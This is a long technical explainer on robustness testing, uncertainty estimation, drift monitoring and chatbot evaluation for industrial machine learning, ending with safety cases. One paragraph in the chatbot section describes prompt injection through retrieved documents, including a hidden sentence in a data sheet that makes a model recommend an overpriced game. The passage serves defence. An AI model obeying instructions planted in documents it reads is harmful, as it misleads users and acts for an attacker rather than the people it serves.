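The statistical methods in the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 fall between ordinary tests and proofs. In one of them, the team sets a critical failure probability in advance and estimates whether the network stays below it. Simple sampling would need about three million samples without a failure to support a bound of one in a million. Multi-level splitting estimates the probability in stages. It might find that one disturbed image in 100 noticeably lowers the network's confidence, that one in 100 of those lowers it a lot, and that one in 100 of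 those changes the verdict. Multiplying the three gives one in a million from a few thousand samples. According to the draft, such methods explore more of the input space than proofs but give no guarantee. The result also depends on the random disturbances the team chose, so "one in a million" applies to the simulated noise, not to conditions in the plant.

For the parts camera, a proof may be most useful for filling the gaps between tested points on a severity curve. Tests at 80% and 60% of normal brightness can't guarantee how the system performs at 70%. Dimming changes only one number, the factor that multiplies all the pixels, so a proof over the whole range is much easier than one in which every pixel varies separately. The proof would cover only the photographs the engineers checked, and only lamps that dim the whole image evenly, as in the formula.

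## Uncertainty estimates and drift monitoring in operation

Tests and proofs use photographs whose correct verdicts the engineers know. In service, the parts camera sorts 10,000 parts a day and nobody knows the correct verdict for each, so the plant can't measure the detection rate directly. The plant can, however, attach an uncertainty estimate to each verdict and compare this week's production with the development data.

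### What a confidence score of 92% means

Most image classifiers return a confidence score with each classification. In an example from the VDA's guide, a model classifies a part as good with 92% confidence. A part with a lower score might go to an inspector. According to the guide, confidence is not the same as accuracy, since a model can be wrong even with a score of 99%.

The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the verdicts are correct. Of 1,000 parts that the camera passes with a score of 92%, about 920 should be good. If only 850 are, the model is overconfident, and if 980 are, it is underconfident. *Wie sicher ist sich die künstliche Intelligenz?*, Kulaga's blog post for the German testing and engineering company IABG, illustrates both errors with a car park that reads number plates and issues a ticket only when the reading is uncertain. An overconfident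 system leads to disputes at the pay machine, and an underconfident one issues tickets to drivers whose plates it read correctly.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reports that uncorrected scores tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number that engineers fit on separate data. If that number is 2, a score of 99% drops to about 91%, because odds of 99 to 1 become √99 to 1, or about 10 to 1. The correction doesn't change the verdict. The VDA expects calibration, with regular checks, in the upper two of its three risk classes.

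Engineers often summarise the remaining error as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose 600 parts have a score of 99% and 97% of those verdicts are correct, while 400 parts have a score of 80% and 85% are correct. The expected calibration error is

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.032

This figure does not distinguish between overconfidence and underconfidence. Here the model is underconfident on the doubtful parts, which adds some inspection time, and overconfident on the parts that no inspector will look at, which is worse.

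A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. A camera that passes every part with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated as long as 1% of parts are defective. A score can also lose its calibration when production conditions change. When the worn tool tripled the defect rate, the chance that a part with a faint grey line was defective rose from 50% to 76%, but a score fitted before the change would still be 50%.

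### Prediction intervals

A model that forecasts a quantity, such as the penicillin concentration in a vessel, needs to express its uncertainty as an interval instead of a score. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes a coverage interval as one that contains the variable's values with a stated probability.

Conformal prediction derives such intervals from past errors and works with any model. For example, engineers might compare 99 forecasts, each from a different batch, with laboratory measurements. They then sort the errors by size and find that the 95th smallest is 1.2 grams per litre. If the next batch is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The interval from 1.2 grams per litre below the forecast to 1.2 above it therefore has a 95% chance of containing the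 true value.

That 95% is an average over all batches. Coverage could be 99% in nine batches out of ten and 59% in the tenth, when a feed pump sticks. The intervals would then be least reliable during a fault, when the operator needs them most, which is a good reason to measure coverage separately in each stress scenario, as the Industrial AI Robustness Card does. The width of the intervals matters too, because intervals can achieve high coverage by being too wide to be useful.

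### Blisters and lion costumes

A camera system that classifies parts only as "good" or "defective" has to divide 100% between the two. It has no class for parts that fit neither, so a blistered part can easily pass as "good" with a score of 99%.

Researchers distinguish two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, as when an image is too blurred to show whether a line is a scratch. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data can reduce it. Blisters are an epistemic problem. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives another example, a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival time. Even if the detection model can't handle the costume, an estimator of epistemic uncertainty should flag the person as something new.

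One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. This takes more computing power, which a small drone may not have, and networks trained on the same images may all miss the same blister. Another way is to measure how far an image lies from the training images, but this also flags harmless differences, such as a chalk mark on a part. For either method, the plant can set the threshold using the test on burred parts described earlier.

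### How the uncertainty wrapper works

Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, gives the task of estimating uncertainty to a separate piece of software. Kläs and Sembach introduced this "uncertainty wrapper" in 2019. It needs no access to the inside of the model, so a firm can add it to a model it has bought. It covers three sources of error:

- Model fit: the model makes mistakes even with good inputs.
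- Input quality: rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes mistakes more likely.
- Scope compliance: someone may be using the model outside the conditions it was built for.

For a model that recognises traffic signs, engineers first collect images with known answers and record conditions such as rain and distance for each. An algorithm uses this data to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts the images into groups with similar error rates. The engineers then run new images through the tree and count the model's errors in each group.

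The wrapper uses an upper bound on the error rate, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, rather than the observed rate. If the model misreads 10 of 1,000 images in a group, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 2.4%. A group of 200 images with no errors still has an upper bound of 3.4%.

A separate check, for example of the car's GPS position, estimates the probability s that the car has left the region the model was built for. Let q be the upper bound for the current group. If every answer outside the region counts as wrong, the total uncertainty is

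u = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)

With q at 2.4% and s at 1%, u is about 3.4%. If the car is certainly outside the region, u is 100%, however clear the image is. A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives three sample outputs for a recognised 50 km/h sign: below 0.2%, below 1.7% and below 100%, the last of which effectively means that the sign reading should be ignored.

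### Traffic signs, pedestrians and blood cells

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested an extended uncertainty wrapper on 1,307 series of photographs of German traffic signs, each taken from an approaching car. The researchers added nine types of defect, such as haze and a steamed-up lens, in combinations drawn from German weather records and road locations. The model misread 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over all the images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper estimated the uncertainty at 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

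The simplest way to combine several images is to multiply their uncertainties, so that two readings with 10% uncertainty each have a combined uncertainty of 1%. Groß and colleagues found the resulting estimates badly overconfident, because fog that spoils one image usually spoils the next.

The same problem probably affects their own 99.9% confidence level, though less severely. A bound of 0.72% at that confidence requires at least 956 independent images without an error. The calibration data came from only 392 series, each reused under 28 sets of simulated conditions, and versions of the same photograph are hardly independent. The experiment also left out the scope check, since all the images were within the intended region.

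A decision tree is easy to inspect, but its uncertainty estimate can jump at a threshold, for example when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tested five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. They compared them by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), where lower is better. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored 0.119, slightly better than the single tree's 0.122. But the part of the score due to overconfidence was 0.059 for the forest and less than 0.000001 for the tree. The tree is therefore the better choice for a safety function, despite its slightly worse total score.

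The blood-cell study by Jöckel and colleagues used real measurements, from 100 healthy donors. Small neural networks identified cell types, and the wrapper gave a range for the share of each type in a sample. The range tended to be wider where the predicted share was wrong. Three samples show how differently a doubtful result can turn out:

- In one, the network was right and the manual labelling was wrong.
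- In another, two cell populations overlapped, so the laboratory would need new blood or different markers.
- In the last, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true share.

Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the range was narrow because cells from the same donor are not independent. They add that collecting independent cells would take an unrealistic number of blood samples. Factory parts from the same batch are not independent either, but a factory can wait for more batches.

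There is less evidence from companies. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes work with IAV, a German automotive engineering firm whose products increasingly use machine learning for control tasks. The work shows industrial interest in the wrapper, but error and alarm figures from vehicles in service would be much stronger evidence. Kulaga considers adoption of uncertainty methods in general still low and reports that developers and users often rely on uncalibrated scores.

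### DIN SPEC 92005

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as DIN SPEC 92005, is the German specification on uncertainty in machine learning. Its requirements and recommendations come under twelve headings:

- what the estimate covers: system dependencies, situation awareness, sources and factors
- how the method is built: separation of concerns, agnosticism and statistical confidence
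- how good the figures are: calibration and overconfidence
- how people and systems use them: understandable results, an understandable method and system integration.

Some of these terms are familiar from the wrapper. In the Fraunhofer IESE papers, "separation of concerns" means that something other than the model estimates the uncertainty, and a "model-agnostic" method works with any model. For the parts camera, the headings suggest asking whether the score changes when the lens is dirty, whether anyone has checked the score for overconfidence, and what the sorting arm does with a doubtful part.

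The specification overlaps with the wrapper because Fraunhofer IESE was involved in both. IABG initiated the specification, and Fraunhofer IESE provided the deputy chairman, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. The annex has two use cases, a drone landing and traffic sign recognition with a wrapper. A firm can reasonably use another method, such as conformal prediction, if it covers the same points.

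The specification sets no limit on acceptable uncertainty for a safety function. DIN expressly excludes such criteria from the document's scope and gives the detection of people in a hazardous area as an example. The maker of the machine guard can therefore use the specification to choose a method, but has to justify separately the uncertainty level at which the robot stops.

An international version, ISO/IEC TS 25223, is in preparation. The British standards body BSI lists the proposal as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. It has much the same structure as the German document. The German economics ministry is funding a 30-month project to support the work, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*.

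### Measuring drift in image brightness

Uncertainty estimates concern single parts, so the plant has to look at many parts together to detect drift. The VDA recommends tracking the error rate and similar measures over time, and using drift detection algorithms such as the population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

For the population stability index, engineers sort a measurement into bins and compare the share of images in each bin during development, e, with the share now, o:

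PSI = Σ (o − e) · ln(o / e)

Suppose the parts camera's images have become brighter:

| Brightness | Expected share | Observed share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bright | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.071 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.208 |

The index is about 0.21. Under a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are harmless and values above 0.25 require action, so this value warrants a closer look. The VDA gives no thresholds, and the rule of thumb is only a convention. If the engineers had merged the dark and medium bins, the same images would have given an index of 0.10. The index also does not account for sample size. With only 20 current images, chance alone would produce an index of at least 0.21 about one time in eight.

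The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest-gap distance from the Robustness Card. At the edges of these bins the gap is 0.15, because 25% of the old images were dark and only 10% of the new ones are. The gap needed for significance depends on the sample size. With 100 old and 100 new images, it is about 0.19 at the 5% level, so 0.15 is not significant. With 10,000 of each, 0.02 is enough. A busy plant will therefore get alarms for changes far too small to matter unless it also sets a minimum gap.

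### An alarm without a fault, and a fault without an alarm

Suppose maintenance fits a new lamp that makes the images brighter, and the camera still finds 98 of every 100 defective parts. The drift index of 0.21 is correct because the images have changed, but the camera works as well as before.

In the earlier case, the customer tightens the specification for hairline scratches and detection falls from 98% to 70%. The images don't change, so the index stays near zero and the confidence scores stay the same.

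The table compares four checks on the camera. The known defective parts are a tray of old rejects that the plant runs past the camera every morning.

| Change | Brightness index | Share of parts rejected | Known defective parts | Fresh verdicts from inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lamp, harmless | Alarm | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Worn tool, three times as many defects | Little change | Alarm | Steady | Detection steady, more defects |
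| New surface finish, detection 85% | Possible alarm | Slight fall | Steady | Alarm |
| Tighter specification, detection 70% | Steady | Steady | Steady | Alarm |

Only fresh verdicts from an inspector reveal both real losses of detection, and collecting enough of them takes a long time because missed defects are rare. With detection down to 85%, about 15 of the 9,915 parts that the camera passes each day are defective. An inspector who rechecks 500 of them at random will find no missed defect nearly half the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector has to recheck about 2,000, which takes almost three hours at five seconds a part. Even then, finding one missed defect is only weak evidence that detection has fallen, because a sample of that size contains one about a third of the time when the camera is working normally.

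Inspectors who recheck only the rejected parts learn about false rejections but not about missed defects. Rechecking the passed parts with the lowest confidence scores finds more missed defects per hour. However, that sample doesn't represent the day's production, and it leaves out any blister that the system passed with 99% confidence.

The only other verdicts come from the customer, who may be slow to complain. If complaints about hairline scratches take six weeks (30 working days) to arrive, the camera will have passed about 1,200 more defective parts than usual by then. The best protection against this failure is an organisational rule that whoever accepts the new drawing must tell whoever looks after the camera.

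The VDA's recommendations are weakest on monitoring. In its guide, it recommends monitoring the data in the upper two risk classes but monitoring the model's quality only in the highest. A plant with a system in the middle class would still be wise to pay for some newly labelled data to check the model's quality.

### Inspect, fall back or stop

When a single verdict is doubtful, the plant can send the part to an inspector. This makes sense if the expected cost of a miss is higher than the cost of the check. If p is the probability that a passed part is defective, C the cost of a missed defect and c the cost of an inspection, the plant should inspect when

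p > c / C

If an inspection costs 5 cents and a missed defect costs €50, a part is worth inspecting when its probability of being defective exceeds 0.1%. This rule depends on the camera's probability estimates being well calibrated. If the camera outputs 0.05% for a part whose true risk is 0.5%, the part goes through unchecked, although the expected loss of 25 cents is five times the cost of inspecting it.

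A drift alarm concerns the whole line, so responding to it takes more work. The plant's full fallback requires about 14 hours of inspection for each day's production. If the plant monitors 20 statistics daily and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get one false alarm a day on average, and people will soon ignore the alarms. Lowering the chance to 0.1% reduces this to about one every 50 days, but real drift will take longer to detect. A sensible compromise is to let a drift alarm trigger quick checks first, such as the light meter and the tray of known defects, and to reserve the full fallback for a measured failure or a condition outside its permitted range.

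Stopping is the obvious response for the machine guard, because a missed person could be injured. False alarms still matter, since workers who lose ten minutes to every needless stop may look for ways to bypass the guard. Other systems can't simply stop. In Kulaga's example, when a drone is uncertain where the landing pad is, it breaks off the landing and hands control to a human operator, who has to be available and ready. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports that calibrated uncertainty estimates can be used to detect and reject faulty outputs from a model that locates a runway from an approaching aircraft.

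The VDA wants firms to settle these responses before the system goes live. In all three risk classes, its guide calls for an operating concept with escalation and contingency plans, named people in charge and conditions for returning to the previous version (rollback). A rollback helps when an update has gone wrong, but not against drift, because the previous version is usually even less suited to the new conditions.

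### Retraining and testing again

Retraining can adapt the camera to a lasting change, such as the new surface finish. Apart from drift, the VDA lists new machine firmware, a different measuring system and new customer requirements among the reasons for an update. Inspectors need to label the new training images. If the plant uses the camera's own verdicts instead to save time, every defect the camera missed enters the training data as a good part, and the new version learns to make the same errors.

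A model's earlier test results no longer apply once it has been retrained. Suppose retraining raises detection on the new finish from 85% to 97% but lowers it on the old finish from 98% to 92%. A test on current production, where nine parts in ten have the new finish, would show a rise from 86.3% to 96.5%. But if the plant went back to its old supplier, the camera would be five points below its 97% limit. The test therefore has to cover the full operating conditions again, with images that the engineers did not use for retraining.

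The uncertainty estimates also need retesting, even if the model has improved. In the traffic sign experiment, the majority vote made the answers more accurate, but when Groß and colleagues applied the original wrapper's estimates to the new answers, the estimates became slightly less well calibrated and more overconfident. After retraining, the plant should recalibrate the scores, check the inspection threshold and decide which images to use as the new reference for drift.

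Before the switch, the plant can also run both versions side by side for a week, with only the old one controlling the arm. Inspectors then need to examine only the parts on which the two disagree. This finds new mistakes with little work, but it misses defects that both versions pass. The VDA requires complete, auditable records of each version's test results only in its highest risk class. A plant in a lower class that doesn't keep such records could struggle to work out later which version passed a defective part and what anyone knew about that version at the time.

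## Products built on bought-in language models

Unlike a plant that retrains its own parts camera, a firm whose product runs on another company's language model may not notice when the model changes. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it composes an answer one prediction at a time. Suppliers often offer these models over the internet, and the buyer adds instructions, company documents and connections to other software.

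Suppose a maker of industrial pumps offers its customers' mechanics a service chatbot. It answers from manuals and service bulletins and can look up spare parts in the stock system. A mechanic asks how tight the cover bolts on the P40 pump should be. The 2019 manual gives 45 newton metres, but a 2024 bulletin lowered this to 38 because the gasket had changed. The right answer is 38, and a mechanic who uses 45 may crack the cover.

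### What the buyer does not control

*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2024), the BSI's guide for companies and authorities, lists 28 risks of language models. Eleven of them arise in proper use, without an attack, and several of these make the tests for the parts camera hard to apply to language models.

Nobody has fully checked the origin and quality of the texts the model learned from. The pump maker therefore can't hold back a set of documents for testing, as it could with photographs, because any manual it has put online may be in the training data. It can still check whether the chatbot's answers come from the bulletin. If engineers change 38 to 41 in a test copy and the chatbot still answers 38, the answer comes from somewhere else.

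The range of inputs is also open, because a mechanic can type anything, whereas the camera receives only pictures of brackets. Alt and colleagues warn that small changes in the input can change the output considerably, and they name spelling mistakes, technical vocabulary and foreign words as causes of wrong answers. They wrote in April 2024 and models have improved a great deal since, so a firm should test its current model on such inputs rather than assume that the weakness remains or has gone.

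Answers also vary between runs, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Let a(x) be the probability that the chatbot gives an acceptable answer to question x, and P(x) the probability that somebody asks it. Then

pass rate = Σ P(x) · a(x)

The supplier of a language model can change all of the model's answers overnight. Alt and colleagues note that buyers often have no say in how a model develops and may not control whether it remains available.

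The BSI counts anyone who configures a model for a particular use, for example by writing a chatbot's instructions, as a developer. It advises firms to do their own risk analysis before they build a language model into their work. Its guide gives a small example from the BSI's own staff, who used a language model to help translate the guide into English. They considered that the German original was already public, so nothing confidential could leak, and that people would proofread the translation for invented content. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* dates a newer edition of the guide to 21 January 2025.

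Some advice for companies doesn't account for how little a buyer can verify about a language model. *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen* (Houdeau and Peissner, 2026), a white paper from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, calls for verified training and operating data, access restrictions and continuous quality control, according to a summary by Cyberagentur, the federal agency for cybersecurity research. A pump maker that builds a product on a bought-in model can verify the manuals it supplies as operating data, but it can't verify the model's training data.

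### How the chatbot finds an answer

Most of the firm's influence lies in the steps around the model. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, which the VDA also recommends for its standards chatbot. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It also turns the question into numbers, picks the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question.

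According to the VDA, access to verified content allows answers to be correct as well as plausible. That holds only if the search finds the right passage and the model uses it. Suppose the search succeeds for 95% of ordinary questions, and the model then answers acceptably 98% of the time. When the search fails, the model guesses from general knowledge and is right 20% of the time. The pass rate is

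0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 94%

If a mechanic mixes German and English, the search finds the right passage only 80% of the time, and the pass rate drops to about 82%. A model that uses the right passage correctly 99.5% of the time would raise the pass rate only to about 84%, while repairing the search would bring it back to 94%. A firm that measures only final answers could spend its money on the wrong component, so it should also record whether the search retrieved the right passage for each test question.

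Long texts can also cause errors. The VDA describes a "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which language models miss information in the middle of long texts, and recommends splitting documents into logical sections to avoid it. Splitting can cause errors too if it separates a table of torques from the heading that names the pump. Engineers can test for the first problem by placing the bulletin first, in the middle and last among the retrieved passages and comparing the answers, and for the second by checking that each passage still identifies its pump.

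### What counts as a robust answer

Two correct answers about the P40 may not share a single sentence, so a test can't rely on word-for-word comparison. MaibornWolff, a German software consultancy, recommends checking whether an answer lies within acceptable limits. For the bolts, an acceptable answer might have to give 38 newton metres, refer to the bulletin and not present 45 as a current value.

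The correct behaviour is sometimes a different answer, or none:

| Disturbance | Example | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "How hard do I tighten the lid on a P40?" | 38 Nm, with the bulletin as source |
| Typing error | "torqe cover blots P40" | The same |
| Mixed languages | "Welches torque für die cover bolts bei der P40?" | The same, in German |
| Wrong model number | "P04" instead of "P40", where both pumps exist | Names the pump the answer is for, or asks |
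| Conflicting documents | Manual gives 45, bulletin gives 38 | 38, with a note that it replaces 45 |
| Missing document | A pump that the firm never made | Admits that it found nothing and gives the hotline number |
| Failed tool call | The stock system doesn't respond | Reports that stock is unknown |

Whoever writes the altered questions has to check that the right answer hasn't changed, as with the camera's simulated faults. The right answer may be different for "P04".

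The conflict between the manual and the bulletin is easier to resolve before a user asks a question. If the firm labels each document with its date and the documents it replaces, ordinary software can exclude the old torque value from the search. Otherwise, the model may receive both passages and have to work out which one applies, or it may receive only the old one.

Tools can fail in different ways, so they need several tests. The stock system may return an error, an empty list or yesterday's figures. An empty list can mean that no part is in stock or that the query was wrong, and a chatbot that confuses the two could lose the sale by telling the mechanic that an available part is out of stock. If the chatbot can also place orders, the confirmation may get lost after an order has gone through. Retrying would then order the gasket twice, unless the ordering software recognises the repeated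 order number.

Retrieved documents can cause another fault because, as Alt and colleagues explain, a language model doesn't distinguish instructions from other text. A command in a document it is supposed to summarise can therefore affect what it does. Manuals are full of commands, and if one is "Send the completed form to the service department", a chatbot with access to email might try to send something. An attacker can also exploit this weakness. In one of the guide's examples, a sentence deep inside a 20-page data sheet makes a model recommend an overpriced game. In both cases, the pump maker's remedy is to give the chatbot only the access it needs. The BSI is also working on security criteria for AI agents, which act through other software, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*.

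### 4,000 answers to 200 questions

A workable test plan for the service chatbot could look like this:

1. The service department picks 200 questions from its hotline records, including rare ones, and experts write down the limits for an acceptable answer to each.
2. For every question the team prepares five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, one with typing errors, one in mixed German and English, and one in workshop shorthand. Another language model can draft them, but its drafts are probably tidier than what a mechanic types with gloves on, so real messages are better.
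3. The chatbot answers each wording four times, in a fresh conversation each time. That makes 200 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 answers.
4. Graders assess each answer against the limits. Tool failures and missing documents have their own, smaller sets.

Suppose 3,760 answers are acceptable, which is 94%. If all 4,000 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 93.3% to 94.7%. But 20 of them always concern the same question, so they are no more independent than repeated photographs of one part. The results by question might be:

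| Number of questions | Acceptable answers to each, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 170 | 20 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 |

The standard deviation of the 200 individual pass rates is about 15.3 percentage points. The standard error of their mean is 15.3/√200, or about 1.1 points, and the interval is 91.9% to 96.1%, almost three times as wide as the first one. More runs per question would hardly narrow the interval, while four times as many questions would roughly halve it. But each question takes 15 minutes of an expert's time, or 50 hours for all 200, whereas the 4,000 answers need only computing time.

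The repeated runs help catch questions that the chatbot answers acceptably only some of the time. A question with a 70% chance of an acceptable answer would usually pass a single run, but it has only a 24% chance of passing four in a row. The share of questions on which the chatbot never failed, 85% in the table, is also worth reporting. Some suppliers offer a setting that reduces randomness, which can raise this share but can just as easily make an occasional mistake permanent.

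The distribution of failures across a question's wordings also helps to identify their cause. If a question has eight acceptable answers because two wordings always succeed and three always fail, this points to a problem in the search. If the eight are scattered over all five wordings, this suggests that the model is switching between two documents.

Software can check the answers for a number and a source. For the rest, firms can use a second language model as the grader, but graders make mistakes as well. If this one accepts 5% of bad answers and rejects 2% of good ones, a chatbot with a true pass rate of 94% will score

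0.98 × 94% + 0.05 × 6% ≈ 92.4%

The firm can correct for the automated grader's errors once people have graded a sample by hand. The grader is probably a bought-in model too, and a new version of it can make an unchanged chatbot look better or worse.

An average over all questions also gives the same weight to a missing source as to a dangerously wrong torque value. For questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, the firm would want no failures, and even 60 such questions without a failure leave an upper bound of about 5% on their failure rate. It is safer not to let the model phrase those answers. The VDA gives this as an option for its own chatbot, which can be restricted to verbatim excerpts and verified summaries.

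### When the supplier changes the model

After a model change, the team reruns all 4,000 answers and compares them question by question. Suppose the new model never fails on 174 questions, up from 170, because 16 questions have become reliable and 12 no longer are. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time, so there is no good evidence that the new model is better or worse overall. The 12 questions still matter, because mechanics may have relied on those answers for a year. Some of them will be false alarms, since a question with a 98% chance of success per answer has a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in 20. The team should therefore run the 12 questions again before it changes anything.

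A new model can perform worse in a particular product even if it is more capable in general, because the firm tuned its instructions to the old model. For instance, the new model may be more likely to answer from general knowledge when the manual it draws on has a gap.

All this assumes that the firm knows about the change. It can ask for a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice before the supplier withdraws it, and provides a period in which both the old and new versions run. It can also run a small daily check, like the tray of known defective parts for the camera. For example, the check could use 30 questions that the chatbot normally gets right 98% of the time. Four or more failures in a day would then happen by chance about once a year, but on about two days in three if the pass rate had dropped to 85%. This check can detect a general decline but will usually miss one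 that affects only a few topics.

The firm could protect itself from unannounced changes to the model by running an openly available one on its own computers. It would then have to maintain the model and decide when an old version had become a disadvantage. Its documents and its customers' questions would still keep changing.

### The car industry's complaint agent and standards chatbot

The VDA's guide gives two detailed examples of how to limit what a language model can get wrong. One concerns the 8D report, the car industry's usual response to a complaint. The report has eight steps, called disciplines. D2 describes the problem, D4 its causes and D5 the corrective actions.

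In the VDA's example, a customer complains that a component fails sporadically. A quality employee enters a few key facts, and a "recording agent" searches earlier reports for similar cases. The employee marks which of these are comparable. A "formulation agent" then drafts the D2 text and prompts for missing details, such as the production period. A "guard agent" checks the draft for mandatory content, contradictions and evidence. Fixed workflow rules block the next step if something is missing, and only an authorised person can release the report. The system records which passages the AI wrote and what people did with them.

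The design's most valuable feature is that its blocking rules don't depend on how well the model writes. However, the rules can only establish that a statement cites an earlier case, not that the case supports it. A guard agent built on the same model as the formulation agent could also make the same mistakes. The VDA itself warns about overconfidence and about gates that are so strict they repeatedly stop work or so loose they let errors through.

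The example also sorts changes to the system into three classes:

- Class A covers linguistic and cosmetic changes, which need a short review by a second person.
- Class B covers functional changes within the same role, such as a new data source. These need tests with representative cases, including old ones that the system used to handle well.
- Class C covers changes to the system's behaviour or risk profile, for instance if the AI starts to assess causes. The firm has to treat the result as a new system.

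The VDA's examples for class A include rewording the text modules that the formulation agent uses for its draft. This classification is too lenient if the model reads those modules, because the BSI warns that small changes in input can have large effects. Rerunning the test cases would take little effort.

The listed examples don't include a new model version from the supplier. A new version fits class B if the system behaves as before and class C if it doesn't, and the firm can only find out by testing. A sensible rule would be to run the complete class B tests for each new version and start a new approval if the results differ noticeably.

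The other example is a chatbot that answers questions about the VDA's own volumes. It may answer only if it has found a valid source there, and it can't search the internet. Experts regularly check its answers to a "golden set" of questions with known correct answers. The operator logs each question and answer with the source and the version of the rules, and tracks how many responses have no source.

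That last figure can mislead, because it also falls when the chatbot cites passages that have little to do with the question. The log should also include the model version, so that staff can later tell whether a wrong answer came from the old model or the new one. The VDA wants changes tested before they go live but critical errors fixed immediately. Both are possible if the golden set runs automatically in a few minutes. The VDA gives no error rates for either system, so the examples show what the industry recommends but not how well those recommendations work.

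### The call for independent tests of frontier models

Third parties might be able to test some of what a manufacturer using a bought-in language model can't. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of especially powerful models, known as frontier models, before they reach the market. Authorities or publicly commissioned independent organisations could carry out the tests. The association's president, Dirk Stenkamp, cited recent safety incidents as the reason for the call.

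*Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper by TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of the TÜV companies, calls for both independent tests and an internationally binding safety framework. According to *Frontier-KI*, a summary published by the IT magazine *manage it* on 3 November 2026, models would be evaluated during development, before release and in operation. The evaluations would consider a model's abilities, its safeguards and the real conditions of use together, and testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of fields such as industrial plants and energy supply. Germany and Europe could then judge risks for themselves even when the developers are elsewhere. As *manage it* stresses, this is a political demand and not existing law, although the AI Act already places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for models that pose a systemic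 risk.

One objection is that the TÜV companies have a commercial interest, since they would be candidates for the work. TÜV-Verband announced their first joint AI certification programme on 26 November in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and developers who assess their own models have a larger one. Public commissioning would help, since the developer could not choose a lenient tester.

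The objection that a general model has no fixed purpose to test against is harder to answer. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie gut KI ist* calls the certification of systems such as ChatGPT difficult and asks whether there will ever be a TÜV sticker for them. A model could pass every general safety test and still tell a mechanic to tighten the P40's bolts to 45 newton metres. The white paper's emphasis on real conditions of use partly answers the objection, but it makes the task much larger, because somebody would have to test the products as well as the models.

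Mandatory tests could also delay updates, including fixes for faults, or lead a supplier to release a model later in Europe than elsewhere. If testing takes six weeks and the supplier changes the model every month, the certificate always applies to an old version. Testers could fully examine only major versions and check smaller changes with a shorter set of tests, provided that suppliers have to report every change. For a firm like the pump maker, that reporting requirement might be more useful than the certificate.

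## Safety arguments for vehicles, trains and machines

The pump maker can keep its language model from giving answers that could injure someone, but a driverless shuttle bus has to detect pedestrians with its camera and stop for them wherever it drives. Its maker can't test the camera on every pedestrian in advance, so it has to argue that its test results also hold for the people on the road. An authority has to decide whether that argument is good enough.

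### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim might be "the shuttle stops for pedestrians at dusk". The evidence consists of test reports, calculations and reviews, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Without this explanation, a reader has no reason to expect that a shuttle that detected 300 pedestrians on a test track in May will do the same on a wet street in November.

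Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree, with a broad claim at the top that splits into narrower ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, mention two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation and Claim-Argument-Evidence. A tree lets a critic point to the exact branch that looks weak, but it can become very large. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a single machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. Zeller and Schnitzer describe its argument as huge, even though the operating conditions are very restricted, and say it is still unclear whether the argument is complete.

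### A pedestrian missed with no part broken

Safety engineers traditionally work with the failure rates of components. Suppose the shuttle's camera hardware fails once in ten million operating hours. At 3,000 hours a year, that is 0.0003 failures a year. Suppose also that a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path at dusk about 20 times a year, and that the neural network processing the camera images misses 1% of these pedestrians. That is 0.2 misses a year, more than 600 times the number of hardware failures, and the camera, cable and processor are working perfectly during these misses.

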